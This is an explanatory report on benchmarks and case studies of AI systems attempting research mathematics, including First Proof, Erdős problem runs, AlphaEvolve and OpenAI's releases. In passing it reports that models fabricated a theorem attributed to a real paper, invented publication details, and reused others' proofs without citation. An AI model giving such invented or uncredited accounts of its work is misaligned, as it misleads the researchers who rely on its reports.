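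ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which models criticise and revise each other's proofs, passed on six problems and cost $3,186 to run. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed on five and cost $4,799. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the base model for both, also passed on five, with one prompt per problem and a total cost of $117. Princeton's Momus, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults, passed on one. ProofCouncil failed on a seventh problem because of server errors. The organisers think it would plausibly have passed, since its base model did, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

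At least one system passed on seven of the ten First Proof problems. Terence Tao cites that figure in his essay for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), and calls First Proof an independent assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics". Tao was a principal investigator on the UCLA entry, but the organisers ran and graded the test without the teams.

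### Which methods the systems used

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved a conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still twist into a Möbius band. He changed the question from smooth paper to surfaces made of distorted triangles, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He expected a successful system either to find its own proof or to recognise his paper and translate the argument. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. This is reuse (level 1), although ProofCouncil's solution also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

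Problem 3 called for a transfer, and no system found it. Take some items whose weights add up to 1, and keep each one independently with probability p. For which values of p is the chance that the kept items weigh at least p always at least p itself? It fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three items of equal weight, a single kept item weighs only a third, so at least two must survive. The chance of that is

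3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had noticed a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a partly solved question about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum of zero or more. They used known results on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and described the connection as the main novelty of their proof. ProofCouncil arrived at a criterion that, after a trivial rescaling, is an instance of the same conjecture, but did not recognise it. It still passed with a different partial answer. It found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The proof for 2/k used a lemma about pairing that seems to be new.

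That lemma, though small, is the batch's best candidate for a new technique (level 3), because it settled cases that nobody is known to have settled before. The referees found the mathematics novel, but they graded it within days of its appearance. Nobody had yet had a chance to reuse it, as was also true of Erdős's proof in 1947.

The most admired solution was ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, which asked for a proof that a heat-flow equation with random noise and an irregular push can settle into at most one long-run statistical pattern. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and people with different specialisms to combine a method from ergodic theory with estimates from the "stochastic sewing lemma", which was not a standard tool for such questions. ProofCouncil used the same lemma in another way, proved a stronger intermediate result, and finished by a classical route. All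 three referees called the solution essentially flawless. It is a clear case of transfer (level 2) because it combined known parts in a new way. The computing for this problem cost $313.

No system came close to solving problem 4. Larry Guth's proof, which took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, depended on a new way to distinguish two similar questions about stretching four-dimensional boxes. ProofCouncil found some of his ideas but, in one referee's words, "not the most novel idea in the solution". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer from it.

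The need for a new idea seems to explain only some of the systems' failures. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the second batch, relays an analysis by ProofCouncil's Johannes Schmitt. On some unsolved problems, the AI never hit on a clever idea that the human proof needed, but on others it took the right approach and failed to work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, says in the same report that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder and may just have been further from the published literature. Two systems also solved Problem 6, although its contributors considered their argument rather novel and had put four to five months of serious effort into the project behind it. At least one of the systems used broadly the same strategy, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem for $11.

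### What the referees complained about

The referees' main complaint was that many solutions proved routine facts in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest step, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to problem 9, for example, explained why (d−1)−b equals d−b−1. None of the solutions to the two most visual problems included a figure.

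The treatment of earlier work was worse. Two of the three translations of Schwartz's proof kept his labels for points and lines but did not cite his paper. The third cited it only as background for another part of the argument. Solutions to problem 1 also failed to cite closely related arguments in papers by Dan Turetsky and others. These omissions occurred even though the harnesses had checked their citations and ChatGPT had been told to cite carefully.

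Citations matter for grading a method as well as for courtesy. Without them, the borrowed parts of a proof look like the system's own work. The referees caught the borrowing in problem 2 partly because Schwartz appears to have been one of them. One reviewer, whose identity the organisers say readers can deduce from the review, was shocked that older papers were in the bibliography and "mine is not".

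### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and replaced the four verdicts with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. It also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Testing took place from 2 to 5 October, and thirty experts again graded anonymous solutions.

ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with help from Anthropic and Google models, got nine of the ten problems right, while GPT-6 Astra alone got seven. According to First Proof (2026), each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, setting aside faults of citation and exposition. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, a difference of about $926 for each of the two additional correct solutions.

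The other three systems did less well. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 models, got four right. Anthropic's Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, got three right and declined to answer five. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and all its solutions contained major errors.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published (2026) | February | June | October |
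| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal | 30 blind referees | 30 blind referees |
| Best score | Aletheia, 6 | ProofCouncil, 6 | ProofCouncil, 9 |
| Problems solved by at least one system | Up to 8, some only partly | 7 | 10 |

Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. If ProofCouncil's 15 successes in the two graded batches had been spread at random over the 20 problems, one of the batches would have had nine or more about 30% of the time. The scoring rules and the proof length limit also changed between batches. Still, the number of successes also rose from five with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven with its successor, at less than a third of the cost.

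Citations improved but remained a weakness. The referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

The UCLA team has since reported high scores for a newer harness, Ansatz, which stores accepted claims, failed approaches and the links between them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nine full solutions in each of the last two batches, including Guth's problem. These results are weaker evidence than the official ones. The team ran Ansatz on the second batch in September, three months after the organisers had published the solutions, so contamination is possible even though the agents had no web access. People also forced a consultation on strategy before Ansatz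 solved Guth's problem. AI models, not human referees, decided which proofs to accept.

One of the team's experiments shows how much that last point matters. The team let the agents that wrote the claims also check them, and the agents rejected 3 of 831. When a fresh AI verifier re-examined 206 of the accepted claims, it rejected 20, and the team had to withdraw one of the seven solutions that this version had apparently found. The 206 were not a random sample, so the error rate among all the accepted claims could be higher or lower.

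### What a test on unpublished lemmas can show

First Proof gives good evidence that AI systems can reuse and transfer techniques. Apart from lapses such as Hairer's sketch, the answers were not on the internet, so the systems could not have looked up a correct proof. In the graded batches, the systems worked without human help and specialists checked the results. Nature describes the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

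But a method can be in the training data even when the answer is not. Schwartz's proof was in a published paper, and so was the idea behind the best answer to Kolda's question. Such problems can still test reuse or transfer, but a pass is little evidence of which level a system has reached until somebody compares the solution with earlier work. The organisers asked the referees of the second batch to do this by noting whether a solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques. Their reports are more informative about invention than the scores.

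The design is much weaker as a test for new techniques. Every problem came with a human proof of a few pages, and most of these proofs relied on existing tools plus one good observation. A system could therefore solve all ten problems without inventing a technique. Some problems, such as Guth's, did require the contributor to find a new approach, but a contributor who has invented a major technique is likely to need more than 12 pages to explain it and will want to publish it.

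Failure on a lemma doesn't show that a system lacked an idea either, since it may have had the right idea and got the details wrong. A correct proof gets the same mark for correctness whether the system invented something along the way or translated an argument from an old paper.

The test does not cover new frameworks (level 4). With the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues described their experiment as covering only the final and best-specified stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the concepts. By the second batch, they still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

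### Blind ratings of research ideas

Proposing ideas is an earlier stage of research and is harder to grade because an idea has no proof to check, so studies usually rely on expert opinion. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

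Forty-nine of the researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style to hide whether a human or the AI had written them. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. When one of the study's authors picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. Both AI averages were higher than the human average by a statistically significant margin. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

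Several findings weaken the case for reading this as a win for AI invention. The human writers mostly came up with their ideas for the study, and on average ranked them as middling by their own standards. The reviewers often disagreed, with 56% agreement on the study's measure, compared with 50% for random scoring. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct, so a proposal that looked novel on its own was often one of many near-copies.

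### When researchers carried out the ideas

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it would work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas by recruiting 43 researchers to carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea written by either a person or the AI, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind.

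When reviewers rated finished papers instead of proposals, scores for novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. Reviewers of the papers could see the experiments and notice missing comparisons, which they could not do from the proposals.

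The fall in novelty scores is the most interesting of these, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether it appeared in earlier work. If the scores had measured only that, they should have stayed about the same. It seems more likely that appealing proposals had been getting credit for novelty that they lost once the results were disappointing. The researchers could adjust details as they worked, and the papers had different reviewers from the proposals, but this was true of both human and AI ideas.

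### When experts looked for copying

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested more directly whether AI-generated research ideas appear in earlier work. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to assume that each was plagiarised and look for the source. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The other documents resembled earlier work to varying degrees, and only a small fraction looked completely new. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly because the documents copied methods rather than wording.

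With 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Experts told to expect copying may see more of it than is there, so confirmation by the original authors matters. But the experts may also have missed some sources, so the figure could be too low.

All three studies used models that are now well out of date, so their results are weak evidence of how original the ideas of late-2026 systems are. Their findings about how reviewers judge novelty should stay relevant for longer. Reviewers call an idea novel when it doesn't match anything they remember, and an AI system trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read can easily produce an unoriginal idea that seems novel to them. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of real novelty unless someone, preferably an expert in that subfield, has also searched for an earlier source. Even then, reviewers who have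 seen only a proposal don't know whether the idea works in practice.

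## Systematic runs over lists of open problems

First Proof's organisers published every mark, including the failures, but most reports of AI solving open problems leave failures out. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, presents ten selected results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result.

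Suppose every attempt cost $2,000. If OpenAI made 20 attempts to get the ten proofs, the model succeeded half the time and each proof cost $4,000. If it made 1,000 attempts, the model succeeded 1% of the time and each proof cost $200,000. The proofs are equally good either way, but an evaluator would think the model much more likely to solve its next problem in the first case.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They add that the announcements often omit the cost, the amount of human steering and how much of the solution was already in the literature, and that different models are rarely tested on the same problems. A run over a whole list supplies the denominator, which is the number of problems attempted. With a fixed budget and no human help, it can also address the other gaps, except for contamination from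 solutions already in the literature.

### Google DeepMind's run over 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how, from 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Aletheia's checking component marked 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them working outside their specialisms, quickly cut these to 27 serious candidates. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

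In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to mark, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

| Outcome | Answers | Share of 200 marked | Share of 700 attempted | Level on the working scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% | None |
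| Correct, but for an unintended question | 50 | 25% | 7.1% | Not graded |
| Solution found in the literature | 5 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Independent rediscovery | 4 | 2% | 0.6% | 1, or 0 if recalled from training |
| New solution to part of a problem | 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 1 |
| New solution to a whole problem | 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 1, arguably 2 in one case |

Based on the 200, an answer that Aletheia has approved has a 6.5% chance of being right and to the point, which is the relevant rate for deciding whether to trust it. The agent's success rate on open Erdős problems is 1.9% out of the 700, or 0.6% counting only new solutions. The rate out of 700 could be slightly too low, because people did not mark the 488 answers that the checker had rejected.

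The grades in the last column are low because the mathematics was mostly easy. For problem 1105, Aletheia only cited and summarised two earlier works. Bloom's page already mentioned one of them, and Aletheia invented publication details for it. Problem 652, one of the two full solutions, follows immediately from published results.

The other full solution, to problem 1051, is the best of the set. The problem belongs to a line of work on whether the sums of rapidly converging series are irrational. Aletheia's proof uses the tail of the series and Mahler's criterion, a classical idea, but Feng and colleagues found no earlier human argument that seemed to have directly inspired it. The proof therefore counts as reuse, though there is a case for calling it transfer. Five mathematicians disagreed about whether the original answer was complete. Four accepted a step that Aletheia had justified with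 "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought it too loose. The team published the proof from another run instead.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have settled any of them, except perhaps Problem 1051.

### Right answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were mathematically empty, because Aletheia had interpreted the problems in ways that missed their point and often made them trivial. It usually did so because a definition was ambiguous. Bloom's site sets conventions for terms that mathematicians use in more than one sense, such as "completeness", which can be strong or weak, but nobody had given Aletheia those conventions.

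In other cases the question was written down incorrectly. Problem 75 asks for a network of points and lines that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, but in which every large finite piece contains a big group of points with no lines among them. Aletheia answered the question correctly as written, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Outside experts then explained that the intended question also limits how many points the whole network may have. Erdős had left out this limit in a 1995 paper, though he included it elsewhere, and Bloom's site copied the problem faithfully from that paper.

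An evaluator who checked only for technical correctness would have reported a success rate of 31.5% instead of 6.5%. Lean would not have prevented this, since a proof checker accepts a valid proof of any statement it is given.

### Solutions that were already in print

The hardest and longest part of the project was finding out whether the solutions already existed. The team once counted nine new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* records that the first public version listed five, and the revision of 5 February 2026 listed four. The count fell each time because earlier solutions turned up in the literature, not because of mistakes in the mathematics.

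Searching for prior art can show that a solution isn't new, but not how the system got it. This makes "subconscious plagiarism" from training data a problem for grading. A second internal model at Google DeepMind proved a stronger version of problem 75, and the team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which the model had not cited. The team had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it. The uncertainty is only between levels 0 and 1 when a proof is easy, but it is much wider when the proof is clever, because a model that recalled an inventive argument from a forgotten paper would appear to have invented it.

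Several public announcements had already had this problem. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT led Sawhney to a paper that answered an open question, one of a batch of such finds. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), he and Mark Sellke list ten problems for which they located published solutions, and ten more with notable partial progress in print. The model had done a useful literature search, but Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, had first presented the first ten on social media as previously unsolved problems. He deleted the post after Bloom objected.

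Similar mistakes followed. Social media users briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, but Aletheia had already located an earlier solution. People also announced AI solutions to problems 281, 397 and 1026 as new before earlier solutions turned up in the literature, though the AI's proof for 281 was different from the older one.

Some solutions that survived the search still closely resemble human work. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments, and three of them appear to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also describes 728 as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

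Feng and colleagues say it is very unusual for human results to be redundant in this way. Their explanation is that these solutions are so simple nobody would have noticed them if a person had produced them. They think it plausible that people also found the remaining "new" solutions years ago but never thought them worth publishing.

### Evolving programs against a score

Unlike Aletheia, which writes proofs, AlphaEvolve writes programs. It is also from Google DeepMind, and it works on problems where a computer can score a candidate answer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

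They explain the method with a puzzle about networks: join 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating any triangles or any loops of four lines. An ordinary search would start from a random network, add or remove lines, and keep the changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve makes its changes to a program that builds the network:

1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
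2. A fixed piece of code, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores the result. Here the score would be the number of lines, minus a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop.
3. The higher-scoring programs become the material for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

Working with programs helps because good mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best answer to the 50-point puzzle, has a short description, while the many mediocre networks on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have none.

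When the team only wanted a good object, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can produce a program that runs millions of trials, each using little compute. In another mode, the program has to work for every size of the problem, so AlphaEvolve has to find a general pattern.

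AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most of the 67 cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in some. It beat the published bound for an "autocorrelation inequality", which limits how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Doing so with a cheap language model cost only a few dollars. For the finite field Kakeya problem, where the goal is to find small sets that contain a line in every direction, it found a general construction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved that the construction works, and another system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve's constructions for two related problems led Tao to write two further papers.

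A new record doesn't by itself involve a new technique. People designed AlphaEvolve's loop, wrote the scoring code and gave expert advice in the prompts. The search programs AlphaEvolve writes are methods of a sort, but they combine familiar kinds of search, suit one problem each, and are hard to interpret. Most of this is reuse (level 1) on a very large scale. The general constructions more plausibly count as transfer or a higher level, because others can study and build on a rule that works for every size, as Tao did.

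The method also works on only a narrow range of problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score did not improve smoothly as the candidates got better. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and there is usually no obvious way to score a partial proof.

### Harder lists and fixed budgets

With proof checkers, researchers can run an AI system on a list of general statements without a team of graders. Another formal-proof agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in an open Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved.

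Their own benchmark uses a more demanding list. From the 652 problems open on his site in August 2026, Bloom picked those he considered hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 separate conjectures. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean without internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. Four earlier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

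Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, for a total of five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded.

Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. On a first look, the attempts at each problem contain three distinct arguments. This variety is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised a solution would be more likely to produce the same one each time.

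#### A short proof of an old conjecture

One of the five solutions addresses a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that a network of n points with more than (k−2)n/2 lines must contain every tree on k points, where k is at most n. A tree is a connected network without loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases.

Astra's proof counts something in two ways. Put the n points in order, then choose a later position j so that a line joins the first point to the point in position j. If the network has m lines, there are 2m ways to choose the two joined points, n−1 choices for j, and (n−2)! ways to order the remaining points. The total number of choices is therefore

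2m × (n−1) × (n−2)! = 2m(n−1)!.

Suppose the network does not contain some tree on k points. The main part of the proof is an inductive argument showing that the total is then at most (k−2)n!. So 2m(n−1)! is at most (k−2)n!, and dividing by 2(n−1)! shows that m is at most (k−2)n/2. A network with more lines than this must contain the tree.

Counting over all possible orderings is an established method in this field, closely related to the averaging in Erdős's 1947 proof. On present evidence the new proof is transfer (level 2), though the inductive step might belong at a higher level if others can use it elsewhere. Bloom had expected solutions to the problems on his list to contain important new ideas, but warned that some might be surprisingly simple. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their summaries of the five proofs as placeholders until experts have digested them.

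#### Why there is no clean tally

No list directly gives the number of Erdős problems solved by AI. Scientific American's figure of about 100 includes literature searches and conversations with mathematicians. *From Solvers to Research* describes Tao's community wiki as a record of different kinds of activity, in which one problem can have several entries. The number of open problems on Bloom's site fell from 700 in December 2025 to 652 in August 2026, but this drop doesn't measure how many AI solved, because the site keeps adding problems and people also solve some of them.

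Bloom writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, forgotten until his website popularised them, and solvable by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He names three clear exceptions from before the benchmark, problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

### Epoch AI's list of open problems

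Epoch AI, the research organisation where Adamczewski works, also runs a benchmark of open problems that extends beyond Erdős problems. This *FrontierMath* collection had 50 entries at the end of July 2026, each with a purpose-built program that can check proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody had found such a grid, and 668 had been the smallest unsettled size since 2005.

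According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the benchmark sorts problems into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. This addresses Bloom's complaint about treating all Erdős problems alike, since a count of solved problems would weigh a curiosity the same as a breakthrough. Models get four tries at each problem, with web search and computing tools, and a solution counts towards the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

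Deciding who solved a problem has been harder than checking the solution. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, based on a report that credited three people and Claude. A day earlier it had marked a problem on the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, because one of the people involved said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. The label does not indicate how new the method was.

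Epoch AI has removed several problems from its list, some because the checking programs were unreliable and others because they turned out not to be notable enough. One of those had an AI-generated solution. Adamczewski and Bloom also report Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect system could not score 100%. In June 2026 Epoch AI stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, which makes it harder to see the failures behind each success.

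### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more results than any of these runs had produced. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results, all from an unreleased model that attempted about 4,000 research problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

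This time the number of problems attempted is known. The 372 results come to about 9% of them, which leaves some 3,600 failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the attempts. However, the total number of failures doesn't show whether the model does much better in some fields than in others, or whether the failures were near misses.

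This rate is not directly comparable with Aletheia's two full solutions in 700, though it is about twenty times higher. Aletheia's figure comes after months of searching for prior art, which cut the number of new solutions by more than half, while mathematicians had only started to check OpenAI's results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Lean proofs covered 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42%, but Leech and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Fifty of Aletheia's answers had this kind of mismatch.

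OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the others, outsiders can't check whether the prompt suggested a method.

Only about a fifth of the results (78 of 372) are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument rather than finding a single object that breaks a rule. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the New York Times, in a story republished by The Straits Times as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that a human who had produced one of the proofs would get a Fields Medal, "no questions asked". Comments on the methods, which are available for some of the most striking results, are more reserved than the comments on significance.

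The most celebrated result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Yet one commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues called its originality "nothing much", and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, which would count as transfer. The paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers meet a set of divisibility conditions. This could reach level 3 if it can do something no earlier sieve could.

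Another of the proofs shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They could have extended the result to fractions with a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. It depends on two other new results from the same release, both still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so an expert would have to understand three papers before grading the method.

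## Mathematical results whose methods experts have studied

Grading how new a method is takes longer than checking a proof, because someone has to trace each idea back to earlier work. Mathematicians have done this publicly for a few AI results. The best documented are a calculation in arithmetic geometry, the disproofs of two famous conjectures, and an algorithm that overturned two assumptions in computer science. OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform are as striking, but their method is harder to grade.

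### Eigenweights

Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had found a formula for the "arithmetic volume" of certain spaces. The formula takes a weighted sum of the derivatives of an L-function, a relative of the zeta function that can have several variables. They had worked out the weights, called eigenweights, only in simple cases. *Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (Feng, 2026) presents the general answer, which Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found.

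According to Feng and colleagues, the project grew out of a question the company was using to test its models internally. The question was about one family of eigenweights, whose values the three mathematicians already knew. No model could solve it at first. When a later model did, the mathematicians preferred its solution and replaced their own proofs with it. They then gave Aletheia the general problem.

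Each eigenweight comes from integrating a product of power sums, expressions such as x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³. Aletheia rewrote the product in terms of Schur polynomials, a standard family in algebraic combinatorics whose members are labeled by diagrams of boxes. The integral of a Schur polynomial is zero unless its diagram contains a certain rectangle. If it does, the integral is, up to sign, the Schur polynomial of the diagram left after removing the rectangle. The remaining terms form a short alternating sum of "characters", numbers that describe the symmetries of a set of objects.

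For one case with 4 × 4 matrices, the older formula gives an eigenweight as 5 − 10 + 20 − 5 = 10, and the new formula gives it as 2 × 5. The 5 is the number of ways to write the numbers 1 to 5 in a row of three boxes above a row of two so that they increase along each row and down each column.

Aletheia is an unreleased Google DeepMind agent. In the recorded exchange, Feng asked it about one family of groups, then about two more, and got a correct answer each time. He rewrote the answers as a paper and added an introduction. The calculations also settled a question from the earlier work. The main volume formula relies on the assumption that certain operators give the same result in either order, and the calculations showed that this can fail for one family of groups.

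Feng's account supports classifying the work as transfer (level 2). The combinatorial tools are in a standard textbook, but nobody had used them on eigenweights. Being first was not hard, since eigenweights were a recent idea, and a combinatorialist might call the work reuse because the tools are normally used to turn integrals like these into sums over diagrams. Feng is also a leader of the Aletheia project, so his opinion is not independent.

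### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to find an arrangement with many such pairs. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so 16 different steps on the grid have length √65. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √65, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance one. With better choices than 65, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n to any fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

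In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵉ unit distances, for some fixed e above zero. OpenAI asked mathematicians to check the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified version of the proof and nine individual comments on it.

The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b. The new construction generalises them:

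1. Replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of a larger number field. Each number in the field has several versions, called conjugates, which together act as the coordinates of a point in a higher-dimensional space.
2. Find many numbers in the field whose conjugates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of them to a point moves every coordinate by exactly one unit.
3. Take the points in a bounded region of the higher-dimensional space and keep one coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane.
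4. Repeat this with fields of higher and higher degree, so that the number of coordinates, f, grows without limit.

The number of points, n, is at most Aᶠ, and the number of unit distances is at least roughly Bᶠ, for some constants A and B. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

Making B large enough requires many numbers from step 2. They come from an ordinary prime that splits into many factors in the field. One can combine these factors in (k+1)ᶠ ways, for any chosen whole number k. The combinations fall into at most r²ᶠ classes, where r bounds the field's root discriminant, a measure of its complexity. Some class therefore contains at least ((k+1)/r²)ᶠ combinations, and comparing members of the same class produces the numbers of absolute value 1. As long as r stays bounded while the degree grows, choosing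 a large k is enough.

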